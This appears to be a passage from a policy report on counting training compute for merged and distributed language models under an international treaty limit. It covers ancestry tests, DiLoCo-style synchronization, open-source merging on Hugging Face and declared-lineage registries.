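1. Measure how similar the two models' weights are, position by position.
2. Shuffle the neurons of the first model at random, without changing what it computes, and measure again.
3. Repeat the shuffling many times and count how often a shuffled copy is at least as similar as the original.

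If the models are unrelated, the original order is just another random order, no more likely to rank first than any shuffled one. It would rank above all of 99 shuffled copies only once in 100 tries, so if it does, the p-value (the probability of so extreme a result by chance) is 0.01. This p-value is exact whatever data either model was trained on, as long as training treated all neurons alike.

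Shuffling can't easily give very small p-values, because a p-value of one in a billion would take a billion shuffles. Zhu and colleagues developed a faster version of the test, which pairs each neuron in one model with its closest match in the other and checks whether the pairing follows the original order. A standard formula then combines the separate results from each layer.

They tried the tests on 21 public models that share the design of Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama. These form 210 pairs, of which 69 are related. The faster version gave each of the 69 related pairs a p-value below 10^−307, too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models, a mathematics model called Llemma, had been trained on 750 billion more tokens than its ancestor, Llama 2, an increase of 37.5%.

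To check for false alarms, the researchers trained two OLMo models on the same data from different random weights and compared them at four points. The p-values were scattered, as expected for unrelated models, but the lowest was 0.027, which would have been a false alarm at the usual cut-off of 0.05.

That cut-off would be useless for comparing many models anyway. Ten thousand models form about 50 million pairs, so if none were related, even a cut-off of 0.01 would produce about 500,000 false alarms. A cut-off of one in a billion would produce 0.05 on average. Related pairs score so far below one in a billion that this stricter cut-off would miss almost none of them.

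The branches in the treaty example train for longer, relative to their ancestor, than the models Zhu and colleagues tested. Each branch trains on about 1.25 times as many tokens as its ancestor did, compared with 0.375 times for Llemma. The results for Llemma were extreme enough that the test would probably still work, but someone should check this on branches trained at the higher ratio.

### Disguised models and other limits

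A developer who wants to hide a model's origin can alter its weights without changing what the model does, and the exact test then fails. Zhu and colleagues built a more robust test that first realigns the neurons and then checks for agreement between two parts of the network that are hard to alter separately. It works across different architectures and still detected a related model after they retrained any one of its feed-forward layers from scratch. Its results aren't true p-values, although they behaved like p-values on the 141 unrelated pairs.

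The more robust test also works layer by layer. It identified which layers Meta kept when it cut an 8-billion-parameter Llama model down to 3 billion. An inspector could presumably use it the same way to trace individual experts in an assembled network, though there is no guarantee that it withstands every attempt to disguise their origin.

*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes a later method, which compares patterns that stay the same when neurons are reordered or rescaled. It separated descendants from unrelated and distilled models without error on small benchmarks, including GPT-2 models with about 30 million weights. It also correctly classified ten public Llama 2-style models, three related and seven unrelated. But the method compares each score with the scores of models known to be unrelated, so with seven such models, the lowest possible p-value is one in eight.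 It also requires both models to have the same depth and width.

Neither method can distinguish a parent from a child, or either from a sibling. A merged model, its parents and any unused branches would all show up as relatives, so the result doesn't show which files someone averaged. Thakur and Khoury report that merged models show partial ancestry, which may help when an inspector already has a suspected parent to compare, but reconstructing a whole family tree is harder.

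A positive result also doesn't show how much compute the two models share. According to *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), the random weights a model starts from leave a mark that remains detectable throughout training. Two models could therefore match because their developers used the same code and random seed, even if the models shared no training. To apply the count-once rule, an inspector would need to establish what the common ancestor was and how much compute went into it.

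### Ancestry as evidence of coordination

A treaty body that finds that two models share an ancestor will want to know whether their developers worked together. The more often unconnected developers share an ancestor anyway, the weaker this evidence of coordination is. If unconnected developers share an ancestor with probability p, and coordinated developers always do, then finding a shared ancestor multiplies the odds of coordination by 1/p.

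For models built on open weights, p is large. The Gladia research group counted 841,347 models on the sharing site Hugging Face in August 2024 and 1,957,743 a year later. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) describes many organizations deriving models from the same bases. In Zhu and colleagues' set of 21 models from companies and nonprofits, a third of all pairs were related. They had chosen models with a common design, so the true share is probably lower. If p were one third, finding a common ancestor would only triple the odds of coordination. An inspector who had put the chance of coordination at 1% would raise it to about 3%, which is too low to justify an accusation.

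The calculation changes greatly if the ancestor's developer never released it. Suppose only one pair of unconnected developers in 10,000 would share such an ancestor. The same inspector's estimate would then rise from 1% to about 99%. The figure of one in 10,000 is invented, and the real one depends on how well developers guard their weights. Unreleased models do leak. Miqu-70B, which Zhu and colleagues' tests confirmed was related to Llama 2, was a leaked model from the French company Mistral. After the leak, anyone could have built on Miqu without dealing with Mistral. The treaty body would have to rule out leaks, theft and licensing before it inferred a joint plan.

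Ancestry tests would still help officials decide where to look. The Coalition Technical Body in MIRI's draft could not test every possible average of fifty models, but it could test all 1,225 pairs for common ancestry. It could first set aside the models that match a well-known open ancestor, then look for groups of models that are related to each other but not to any public model. Officials could ask who trained the ancestor of such a group and why several developers had it.

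If the five branches in the treaty example came from an unreleased ancestor, this procedure would very likely expose them before anyone merged them. If they came from a popular open model, they would look like thousands of other models built from it, and officials would need other evidence of a plan, such as training subjects that fit together suspiciously well, shared funding or messages between the developers.

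## When infrequent synchronization makes one training run or several merged ones

Developers already combine copies of a model in ordinary training. A large model needs thousands of chips, so the developer puts a copy on each group of chips and gives each copy a different part of the batch. After each step, the groups average the changes they have calculated, which keeps the copies identical. This is called data-parallel training, and regulators would count it as one run.

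If the copies take many steps before combining, they diverge, and combining them is more like a merge. Combining them only once, at the end of training, is a merge. A treaty with a per-run rule has to specify how rarely the copies can combine and still count as one run.

### From every step to once at the end

In an older method called local SGD, each copy of the model trains alone for H steps, the synchronization interval, before the copies average their weights. Developers lengthen the interval because averaging after every step requires very fast connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that training a model of 671 billion weights this way over internet connections would take 5,000 years.

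Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted this idea to language models at Google DeepMind. Their method works as follows:

1. Every worker, meaning a group of chips that may have its own data center, receives the same starting weights and its own share of the data.
2. Each worker trains its copy alone for H steps, called inner steps.
3. Each worker compares its copy with the starting weights to find how far every weight has moved.
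4. The workers average these changes.
5. An outer update applies the average change to the starting weights. It usually includes momentum, which carries over part of the changes from earlier rounds.
6. Every worker receives the result, and the next round begins.

For k copies, the outer update without momentum is:

θ_new = θ_start + (η / k) × [(θ_1 − θ_start) + … + (θ_k − θ_start)]

Here η is the outer learning rate, which sets the size of the update. This is the formula for task arithmetic, with λ equal to η / k and the last synchronized model as the common ancestor. An η of 1 therefore gives a plain average.

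Douillard and colleagues point out that their method is data-parallel training when it uses simple updates and synchronizes after every step, and that it produces a model soup when it uses a single round and no momentum. The same program can therefore carry out an ordinary run or a merge, depending mainly on H, the number of steps between synchronizations.

### How quality changes with the interval

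Douillard and colleagues trained eight copies of a model with 150 million weights, each on text about different subjects. After 24,000 steps of shared training, the copies trained for another 64,000 steps and synchronized every 500. The final model had a perplexity of 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 of a data-parallel model trained with the same compute and data. Lengthening the interval from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

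Adding copies helped much less. Going from 8 copies to 64 used eight times as much compute after the shared stage but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. This waste alone is a weak argument for discounting the extra copies' compute, because ordinary parallel training also wastes compute, and regulators don't discount a run for using inefficiently large batches. In the same experiments, a single model trained with batches eight times as large reached a perplexity of 15.30, while one trained for eight times as many steps reached 14.72 with the same compute.

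Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured the effect of model size. They trained each model on a fixed amount of data, divided it among the copies, and synchronized every 30 steps. The table gives the change in loss compared with data-parallel training:

| Weights | Two copies | Four copies | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|
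| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

These percentages are easier to interpret as compute. In this study, the loss of data-parallel models fell in proportion to N^(−0.0953), where N is the number of weights, and compute grew with the square of N because larger models received more data. By that relationship, a loss 1.1% higher corresponds to about 20% less compute, and a loss 0.3% higher to about 6% less. Copies that synchronize every 30 steps therefore seem to use most of their combined compute well. (Momentum hides some of the cost of splitting, since even a single copy trained with outer updates did slightly better than ordinary training.)

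Charles and colleagues also tested synchronization intervals of up to 300 steps. Beyond the shortest intervals, loss rose with the interval, but it rose less for larger models. A developer with a 70-billion-weight model might therefore be able to wait longer between synchronizations than these small experiments suggest.

A newer version of the method doesn't require the copies to keep pace with each other. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), a central program collects weights from whichever copies are ready and gives more influence to those that have processed more data. With eight copies and an interval of 24 steps, a model of 5 billion weights averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for data-parallel training. In another test, the number of copies varied between 4 and 16 during training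 without harming the model, so copies can join and leave during a single run.

All these intervals are far shorter than the one in the treaty example. If each step uses 4 million tokens, one of the five branches trains for about 300,000 steps before the merge. The longest interval Douillard and colleagues tested in 2023 was 2,000 steps. They call combining the models only once, at the end of training, suboptimal, but they did not test this.

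In Branch-Train-Merge, an equal average of eight branches with 1.3 billion weights each had a loss about 9% higher than joint training. When Charles and colleagues trained eight copies of the same size and synchronized every 30 steps, the loss was only 1.3% higher. This is the closest comparison, but it is rough because the two studies used different data and recipes. It suggests that a single final average raises the loss much more than frequent averaging does. Repeating the small-scale version of the five-branch experiment with 10, 100 and 1,000 synchronizations could show at what point having fewer synchronizations starts to raise the loss. At MIRI's price, each repetition would cost about $2,500.

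### Training runs over the internet

INTELLECT-1, a model of 10 billion weights, was an early large test of these methods outside a single company's data centers. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, report that 30 independent providers on three continents contributed machines, with up to 14 working at once. Each machine trained alone for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, and then the machines typically spent two to eight minutes combining their changes. Training on a trillion tokens took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

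In the same project, Jaghouar and colleagues also used merging in the usual sense. After pre-training, they fine-tuned the model in many separate runs and made 16 merges from the results. Most people would call the pre-training one run and the fine-tuning several, although the developers combined separately trained copies in both stages.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the largest completed run of this kind by compute. The model has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which comes to 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or nearly half the limit in MIRI's draft. At least 70 participants joined and left as they liked, and each round used contributions from no more than 20. A round consisted of 30 training steps over 20 minutes, followed by about 70 seconds of communication.

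For most of the run, the outer learning rate was 1 and there was no momentum, so each round simply averaged the contributions, apart from compression and some scaling of unusually large ones. Taken literally, this makes Covenant-72B the product of thousands of successive merges. It scored 67.1% on a broad set of exam questions, compared with 65.6% for Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 2, which trained on nearly twice as much text in a conventional cluster. Llama 2 did better on several other tests, and the training data differed. The newsletter issue *ImportAI 449* likened Covenant-72B to a standard model from 2023 or 2024.

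Other projects divide the work differently. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes reinforcement learning of a 32-billion-weight model across a network that anyone could join. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz reports an early pre-training run for a 100-billion-weight model whose layers are spread across machines in 16 stages. No machine in Cruz's run holds a complete copy of the model, so there are no finished models to merge, and this is clearly one run however far apart the machines are.

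Rahman (2026) found in the MIRI study *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that low-communication training weakens limits on cluster size. If inspectors can rely less on seeing large clusters, the legal definition of a training run matters more.

### Where a treaty could draw the line

A treaty could count separate copies of a model as one training run if they combine within a set number of steps or a set time, or if they exchange more than a set amount of data. It could instead count them as one run if the participants had a common plan or were under common control.

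The developer in the five-branch example trains each branch for 300,000 steps and merges once. The merged model contains 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP of training.

The other involves strangers who start from a public model of the same size, trained with 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Each week, ten people train their own copies with 10^21 FLOP each and post the results. Someone averages the ten copies, and different people start from that average the following week. Nobody organizes this. After 100 weeks, the latest average contains 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP of training.

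Both models contain more training than a limit of 10^24 would allow in a single run, but none of the five definitions reliably covers both:

| Copies form one run if they | Developer who merges once | Strangers who merge every week |
|---|---|---|
| Combine within 10,000 steps | Separate runs | One run |
| Combine within a day | Depends on the number of chips | Separate runs |
| Exchange more than a set amount of data | Probably separate runs | Probably one run |
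| Follow a common plan | One run, if inspectors can prove the plan | Separate runs |
| Are under common control | One run | Separate runs |

A test based on the **number of steps** between averages misclassifies both cases if the aim is to identify a coordinated effort. With batches of 500,000 tokens, each stranger trains for about 4,800 steps between averages, so the test counts 1,000 small projects by unconnected people as a single run. It counts the developer's coordinated branches as separate runs. The number of steps is also easy to change, because doubling the batch size halves the steps needed for the same data.

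The result of a test based on **length of time** depends on how many chips the developer has. With 1,000 H100s per branch, the five branches train for nearly six days before the merge and count as separate runs. With 10,000 per branch, the same computation takes about 14 hours and counts as one run. A developer could also finish the branches quickly and wait a day before averaging them to have them count as separate runs.

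**A threshold on the amount of data exchanged** works poorly because developers can compress what they send. Covenant-72B's participants compressed their changes by a factor of more than 146. With that much compression, two days of continuous training takes no more communication per participant than one uncompressed exchange. The strangers also pass around 1,000 complete models in 100 weeks, while the developer needs to bring together only five, so a data threshold would tend to apply to the strangers before the developer.

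Limits on data traffic between machines may still be useful as a physical control on chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, built a prototype that restricts this traffic so that the machines can run models but not train large ones. They concluded that the basic mechanism still worked against DiLoCo, which reduced the traffic by a factor of about 100. Their tests were small, and a traffic limit does not prevent developers from training separate branches that need no contact until training ends.

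**A common plan** comes closest to what people usually mean by a single project. It covers both the developer and Covenant-72B, whose participants all followed one published protocol. But inspectors would have to establish when the developer decided to merge. That decision may really come late, as Khalifa and colleagues merged 16 models that Cohere had already produced as separate attempts at one product. Under this definition, the same five branches could count as one run or five, depending on when the developer decided to merge them.

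**Common control** is easier to prove, because ownership and payments leave records. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers it feasible in the near term for cloud companies to check who ultimately owns a customer. However, a customer can divide the work among several companies, which would notice only if they shared information. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call this "compute structuring" when it is done to avoid oversight.

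Kryś and colleagues also distinguish distributed training, in which one organization coordinates several sites, from decentralized training, in which a community contributes chips without a central coordinator. Common control covers the first kind but not a fully decentralized run. Covenant-72B falls between the two. A validator program chose which contributions to use, but the run's designers neither controlled who joined nor owned all the chips.

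If a treaty had to use one of these definitions, common control would probably be the most workable, with common plan added to cover open projects like Covenant-72B. That still wouldn't cover the strangers. Adding a limit on steps would, but it would make people who had never heard of each other participants in the same illegal run.

### A total that does not depend on the interval

Under the count-once rule, the treaty doesn't need any of these definitions. In the five-branch example, the ancestor takes 4 × 10^23 FLOP and each branch takes another 5 × 10^23. The total is 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP whether the branches synchronize after every step, every 30 steps or once at the end, because the timing doesn't change how much training they do.

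Under the other rules, the result depends on how an inspector classifies the same work:

| Rule | One run | Five branches and a merge |
|---|---|---|
| Count-once | 2.9 × 10^24 | 2.9 × 10^24 |
| Summed-parent, counting the ancestor five times | 2.9 × 10^24 | 4.5 × 10^24 |
| Largest-parent | 2.9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^23 |
| Per-run, largest single run | 2.9 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^23 |

(The first column assumes that the ancestor's training is part of the same run. If the treaty treats it as a separate run, the per-run figure falls from 2.5 × 10^24 instead of 2.9 × 10^24.)

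The per-run rule gives developers a strong incentive to synchronize just rarely enough that their branches count as separate runs. Suppose the line is an interval of 10,000 steps. A developer who synchronizes the five branches every 9,999 steps has done one run at nearly three times the limit. At an interval of 10,001 steps, the branches are separate runs, each at most half the limit, and all are lawful. The two extra steps would make no noticeable difference to the model. Moving the line would change the interval developers choose but not remove the incentive.

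The largest-parent rule also needs a definition that separates merging from ordinary training. If the rule applied to every synchronization, it would count only one copy's compute even in ordinary data-parallel training, and a developer could reduce the counted total by using more copies.

Counting the ancestor again for each branch errs in the opposite direction, overstating compute, because every synchronized model becomes the common ancestor of the next round. Suppose the five branches synchronize halfway through and again at the end. After the first synchronization, the count is 5 × (4 × 10^23 + 2.5 × 10^23), or 3.25 × 10^24. After the second, it is 5 × (3.25 × 10^24 + 2.5 × 10^23), or 1.75 × 10^25, six times the compute the developer actually used. With ten evenly spaced synchronizations, the count reaches 4.5 × 10^30. This is a much stronger argument for counting shared compute once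 than the wording of the EU guidelines, since counting it more than once gives absurd totals when copies combine often.

Five branches that combine every 30 steps will probably make a better model than five that combine only at the end, but the count-once rule gives both the same total. The rule will therefore overstate the capability of some models merged late. That error seems easier to accept than letting a developer cut the official figure by a factor of 5.8 by changing one setting.

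The rule also requires more information than a per-run rule does. An inspector has to know every contribution to the strangers' model over 100 weeks to calculate the total of 1.4 × 10^24. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent way to check whether distributed training has crossed a reporting boundary.

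The treaty would also have to specify whether discarded work counts. In an average round of Covenant-72B, about 24 participants submitted changes, but the validator accepted only about 17. If the others did similar amounts of training, including their work would raise the total from 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP to about 6.9 × 10^23. As with the rejected copies in a model soup, Erben and colleagues' test would exclude this work and Aguirre's causal graph would probably include it. Including it is more practical for a treaty that relies on monitoring chips, since inspectors can see that a chip is training without knowing whether anyone later used the result.

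## What a summed-parent rule would do to open-source merging

The strangers who average one another's models every week are hypothetical, but people on Hugging Face do something similar without a fixed schedule. The site held about 3.3 million models in late November 2026, according to Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, and most open language models there are built from other models. A rule that adds up parents' compute would apply to hobbyists and small research groups as well as to developers trying to get around a limit.

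### Who merges models, and how often

Most people who merge open-source models use mergekit, a free program. The user writes a short recipe naming two or more models and a merging method. *LLMTailor* (2026) explains that the program then matches the models' weights by name and writes out a new model. According to its documentation, mergekit can run a merge on an ordinary processor or on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. It also has a web version, and a Hugging Face page called mergekit community collects the models people have made with it.

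Estimates of how common merging is depend heavily on which models are counted. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) counted 14,455 merged models (about 2%) and 243,502 fine-tuned models in a network of 685,139 models with recorded relationships on February 3, 2026. *MERGE³* (Mencattini, Minut and colleagues, 2025) put merges at about 30% of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's ranking of open models on standard tests. Leaderboard data in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) included 143 models descended from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, of which 81 were merges.

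People submit models to a leaderboard hoping to rank well, so merges are probably overrepresented there. The 2% figure is probably too low, because it relies on developers labeling their merges. In *Add merge tag*, ThiloteE complained to one developer about an unlabeled merge because such merges made the leaderboard harder to filter. Counting merges also understates their influence. In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found that merged language models had 30% more influence than their unmerged siblings, measured by downloads of their descendants.

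Many people merge models that are already merges. A page called MergeFuel offers models that a hobbyist made only as ingredients for further merging. In *merge_models*, another user, afouda, lists a source model called Mistral-7B-Merge-14, whose name suggests that it already combined fourteen models. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to fill in missing labels and found that many merges that had looked like single steps belonged to longer chains. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) found some lineages nearly 40 generations deep, though merges were much rarer than other steps.

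Nearly all this activity builds on a few base models. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced 109,211 models and found that 90.1% of them descended from 161 base models. A rule that counts a shared ancestor once for each parent would therefore count the same few training runs many times.

### Counting one ancestor fourteen times

Training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta used for Llama 3, takes 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, by the usual formula. Fourteen people might each fine-tune a copy on a billion tokens, which takes 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP per copy, and someone might then average the resulting weights.

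If every parent counts in full, the merged model's total is 14 × 7.2 × 10^23, or 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If the ancestor counts only once, the total is still 7.2 × 10^23, because all fourteen rounds of fine-tuning add less than 0.1%. With full counting, a merge of just two versions would total 1.44 × 10^24, which exceeds a treaty limit of 10^24.

The size of the error depends on how much training the branches did. With A for the ancestor's compute, B for each branch's further compute and n for the number of branches, full counting overstates the total by this factor:

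n(A + B) / (A + nB)

The factor is 1.55 for the developer with five heavily trained branches and almost exactly 14 for the fourteen fine-tuned versions. Full counting is therefore harshest on the people who add the least computation and comparatively lenient toward the developer a treaty should worry about.

Merging the merges makes this worse. Suppose people merge versions of the same model in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on:

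| Rounds of merging | Versions used | Every parent in full | Ancestor once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.4 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.9 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.4 × 10^26 | 7.7 × 10^23 |

In practice, people would often reuse the same popular versions. The full count would keep doubling anyway, while the total with the ancestor counted once would stop growing as soon as nobody added a new version. (Fine-tuning steps in a chain don't double anything, so a lineage 40 generations deep is only a problem if many of its steps are merges.)

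Merges of larger models reach the EU threshold with far fewer parents. The recipe that Pipatanakul and colleagues published for their Thai reasoning model lists two descendants of Llama 3.1 70B, with Llama 3.1 70B itself as the base. If Llama 3.1 70B also trained on about 15 trillion tokens, its training took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting both descendants in full gives 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, or 1.9 × 10^25 if the base also counts as a parent, although the project's fine-tuning cost only $120.

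### The case against the rule

Regulators defend compute limits partly by saying that a high threshold mainly affects the best-funded companies. Open-source developers can fairly reply that counting every parent's training compute in full reverses this. A company that can afford a single run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP stays within the treaty limit, while a student who averages two free models on a laptop exceeds it. Mencattini and colleagues developed a method, intended to democratize merging, that searches for good merges on one consumer graphics card by testing candidates on 2% of the usual data. People with that kind of equipment can't train a comparable model from scratch instead.

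Banning the student's merge would also achieve little while both parents stayed on the site. The rule would penalize honesty, because the same file would count as 10^25 FLOP if its uploader listed fourteen parents but only 7.2 × 10^23 if they listed one. Since listing parents is voluntary on Hugging Face, many people would presumably stop doing it, and inspectors would lose the information they need to apply any counting rule.

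The objection is a very strong argument against counting an ancestor more than once, but a much weaker one for exempting open-source merging altogether. Merging is no longer confined to small models. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes combining DeepSeek models of 671 billion weights without any training. And if volunteers were exempt, the developer with five large branches could publish them and wait for a volunteer to average them.

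### Where the AI Act's open-source exemptions stop

The AI Act treats open-source models more leniently in some respects. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the provider of an open-source general-purpose model doesn't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. An open-source provider outside the EU doesn't need to appoint a representative there. All providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data, because publishing weights reveals little about either.

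To qualify, a provider must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, and must not charge for the model. The license must let anyone use, modify and redistribute it. Licenses that allow only research or non-commercial use don't qualify, nor do those that require large companies to seek separate permission. Merges could have trouble qualifying because they may inherit conditions from several parents. Laufer and colleagues found that developers often release a derived model under a looser license than its parent's, sometimes apparently in breach of the parent's terms.

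The exemptions end when a model poses systemic risk. The Commission reasons that open models help research and innovation and are already fairly transparent, which justifies lifting transparency duties. But openness doesn't show that a powerful model is safe, so it can't replace the duties to test the model and reduce its risks.

This is sensible for a model that really is among the most advanced. But with repeated counting, a merge of thirteen fine-tuned versions totals 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP and keeps the exemptions, while adding a fourteenth version removes them. Whoever is responsible for the model (a separate legal question) would then have two weeks to notify the Commission and would have to secure weights that anyone can already download.

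### Ways to narrow the rule

Counting each ancestor once solves most of the problem. Under a limit of 10^24, a merge could then combine about 5,800 versions of the 8-billion-weight ancestor, each fine-tuned on a billion tokens. The rule would still allow merges that are dangerous because of the skills they combine rather than the amount of training, but no compute limit would catch those. Someone could also evade the limit by falsely claiming that two unrelated parents share an ancestor. And the rule doesn't help when the ancestor alone is over the limit, as Llama 3.1 70B would be under MIRI's draft.

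**Exempting merges that add little unique compute** would help in that last case. The Commission already has a similar test for people who modify someone else's model. As a rule of thumb, they take on a provider's duties only if the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original training. A one-third allowance would be easy to exploit if it applied to each merge separately, because eight successive merges, each adding just under a third, would multiply the total nearly tenfold. A treaty should therefore count all the compute added since the original ancestor, and preferably make the allowance a fixed amount. An allowance of 10^22 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft requires developers to report a run, would cover about 200 of the fine-tuned versions.

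That allowance would let through merges that gain a lot from a little training. Exempting merges that add little capability instead would be less practical than the compute test, because nobody can identify those merges without testing them. There may be many of them, since *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that merging is not universally reliable.

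**Exempting models older than the agreement** would protect the merges people make today. It would also allow merges of the largest existing models, including ones with no shared ancestor, even if future methods made those merges more capable. The exemption would cover fewer merges as people moved to newer models. The AI Act only gives older models a delay. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply. Someone else's new merge of old models probably wouldn't qualify, because the delay applies to the model that was already on the market.

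The EU already lets developers rebut the presumption, and the developer of an 8-billion-weight merge should succeed easily. The Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time, a standard that rises every year. However, it also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, and a small model merged over ten rounds would seem to be 74 times over. If only a tenth of the merges counted in February needed a decision, the Commission would have more than 1,400 cases, nearly all of them pointless.

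If test results can exempt a merge from the rule, merges with dangerous skills that the tests miss will get through. Benchmark estimates that take little compute, like those of Mencattini and colleagues, could show that a merge is mediocre overall, but not that it lacks a particular dangerous skill. Under a treaty that bans models, regulators can't wait to test each merge. They might instead test a sample of merges from one popular ancestor and then clear the whole family, but they could miss an unusual member.

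### Merges with no shared ancestor

Even if the compute of shared ancestors is counted only once, the rule still counts the full compute of both parents when they come from separate pre-training runs. Two unrelated models like the 8-billion-weight one total 1.44 × 10^24 FLOP. Under a limit of 10^24, a merge of any two unrelated models of that size would be over if each had trained on more than about 10.4 trillion tokens. People run models of this size at home. Exceeding the EU's threshold takes much larger parents, such as two unrelated 70-billion-weight models trained on 15 trillion tokens each.

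Plain averages of separately trained models are nearly always useless, so losing them would matter to few people. The more realistic case is assembling the models as a mixture of experts, which mergekit supports. The full sum may not be too high for these mixtures. The small Symphony-MoE network outperformed its best parent, but until someone tests larger models, a regulator can't tell whether counting both parents overstates the result by a factor of two or hardly at all.

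These cases may become more common. Laufer and colleagues suggest that as merging spreads, nearly all the models on Hugging Face could become part of one family. Each merge between families would add another ancestor's entire compute to the total, even if that ancestor supplied only 1% of the weights, and later merges would never remove it. A treaty could ignore ancestors with very small shares, but then a model made from a hundred unrelated ancestors at 1% each would count as having used no compute.

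Approving particular combinations in advance seems safer. Few base models are popular, so a treaty body could merge the most widely used pairs itself, test the results, and publish a list of pairs that anyone may merge.

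## Whether declared model lineage can be recorded and checked

A list of approved pairs works only if developers report truthfully which models they merged. Every rule that adds up compute across parent models also depends on truthful reports, because a file of averaged weights doesn't show how many parents it had or how much training each one received. A treaty body would have to start from declared lineage, the developer's account of which models went into a new one and how, and would also need ways to catch false declarations.

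### What a declaration would contain

The simplest design is one record per model. Each record would identify the model's file and its parents' files, describe how the developer trained or combined the parents to make the model, and give the compute used in that step alone. The identifier could be a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program calculates from the file. Anyone who has the file can recalculate the hash, and changing even one weight produces a different hash.

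In the five-branch example, the developer would file seven records:

| | Common ancestor | Each of the five branches | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the file | A | B1 to B5 | M |
| Parents | None | A | B1 to B5, 20% each |
| Parents' common ancestor | None | Not applicable | A |
| Method | Pre-training, 950 billion tokens | Further training, 1.2 trillion tokens | Plain average |
| Compute for this step | 4 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^11 |

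To find the total, an inspector follows the parents' hashes back until there are no more, crosses out repeats and adds up the compute for the rest. The ancestor's hash comes up five times, once for each branch, but its compute enters the sum only once:

4 × 10^23 + 5 × (5 × 10^23) + 3.5 × 10^11 ≈ 2.9 × 10^24

If the developer trained the merged model further, the new file would need an eighth record listing M as its parent. Converting the weights to a lower-precision format also changes the hash, so each converted copy would need a record too. One record could cover a whole distributed run, without separate records for the copies that synchronize during it, because the count-once total is the same however often they combine.

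A hash identifies a file but doesn't prove how much training went into it. The merge itself is much easier to verify. An inspector who has the five branches can repeat the average almost instantly and see whether the hash matches. (For a method such as DARE, which discards changes at random, the record would have to include the random seed.)

Anyone who merges models has to load the parent models' files, so they at least know which files they used. Tracing the origin of training data is much harder. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) found that the developers of the open model OLMo 3 avoided using Llama models directly because of Llama's license. But several steps earlier, someone had used Llama 3.1 to rewrite prompts that ended up in OLMo 3's training data. If a treaty also counted the compute used to train teacher models, developers could fail to declare a teacher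 because they didn't know about it.

### What developers record now

Hugging Face lets people name a model's base model and label the new model as a fine-tune, an adapter, a lower-precision copy or a merge. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that these entries are optional and that the site has no way to verify them. Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of models named a parent. Laufer and colleagues found that 67% of models had a model card, a page of text describing the model, but that cards tended to get shorter and more formulaic from parent to child.

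It is less clear how often the entries are wrong. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) offers a partial check, using the text of model cards without the structured fields. The text named the correct base model for 54.3% of 2,055 derived models, nearly all of them fine-tunes. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) reports that people mostly judge a claimed base model by its metadata and its publisher's reputation, not by technical inspection.

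Merges may be better documented than fine-tunes. Horwitz and colleagues note that popular merging programs typically write the parents' names into the model card. The same programs could calculate the hashes and fill in a treaty record, although a user could still delete that record. Names also stop working as references when models disappear. Of 33,870 models that others had listed as a source, 1,612 were no longer on the site, and one missing image model left 3,038 broken references. A registry would have to keep its records, and preferably some of the weights, after a developer withdrew a model.

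The EU AI Act requires more detail about compute but little about parent models. According to Erben and colleagues, providers of general-purpose models must document the compute, training time and energy they used, along with the model's design and training process, and give these records to the AI Office on request. A provider whose model passes the threshold must also send evidence of that when it notifies the Commission. Erben and colleagues suggest that providers keep details of their chips, utilization, training time, architecture and method of estimating compute. A provider that honestly estimated a merged model's compute would presumably mention the parents, but none of these items explicitly includes their identities. Most of the models people merge today are exempt from this documentation because they are open-source and below the threshold.

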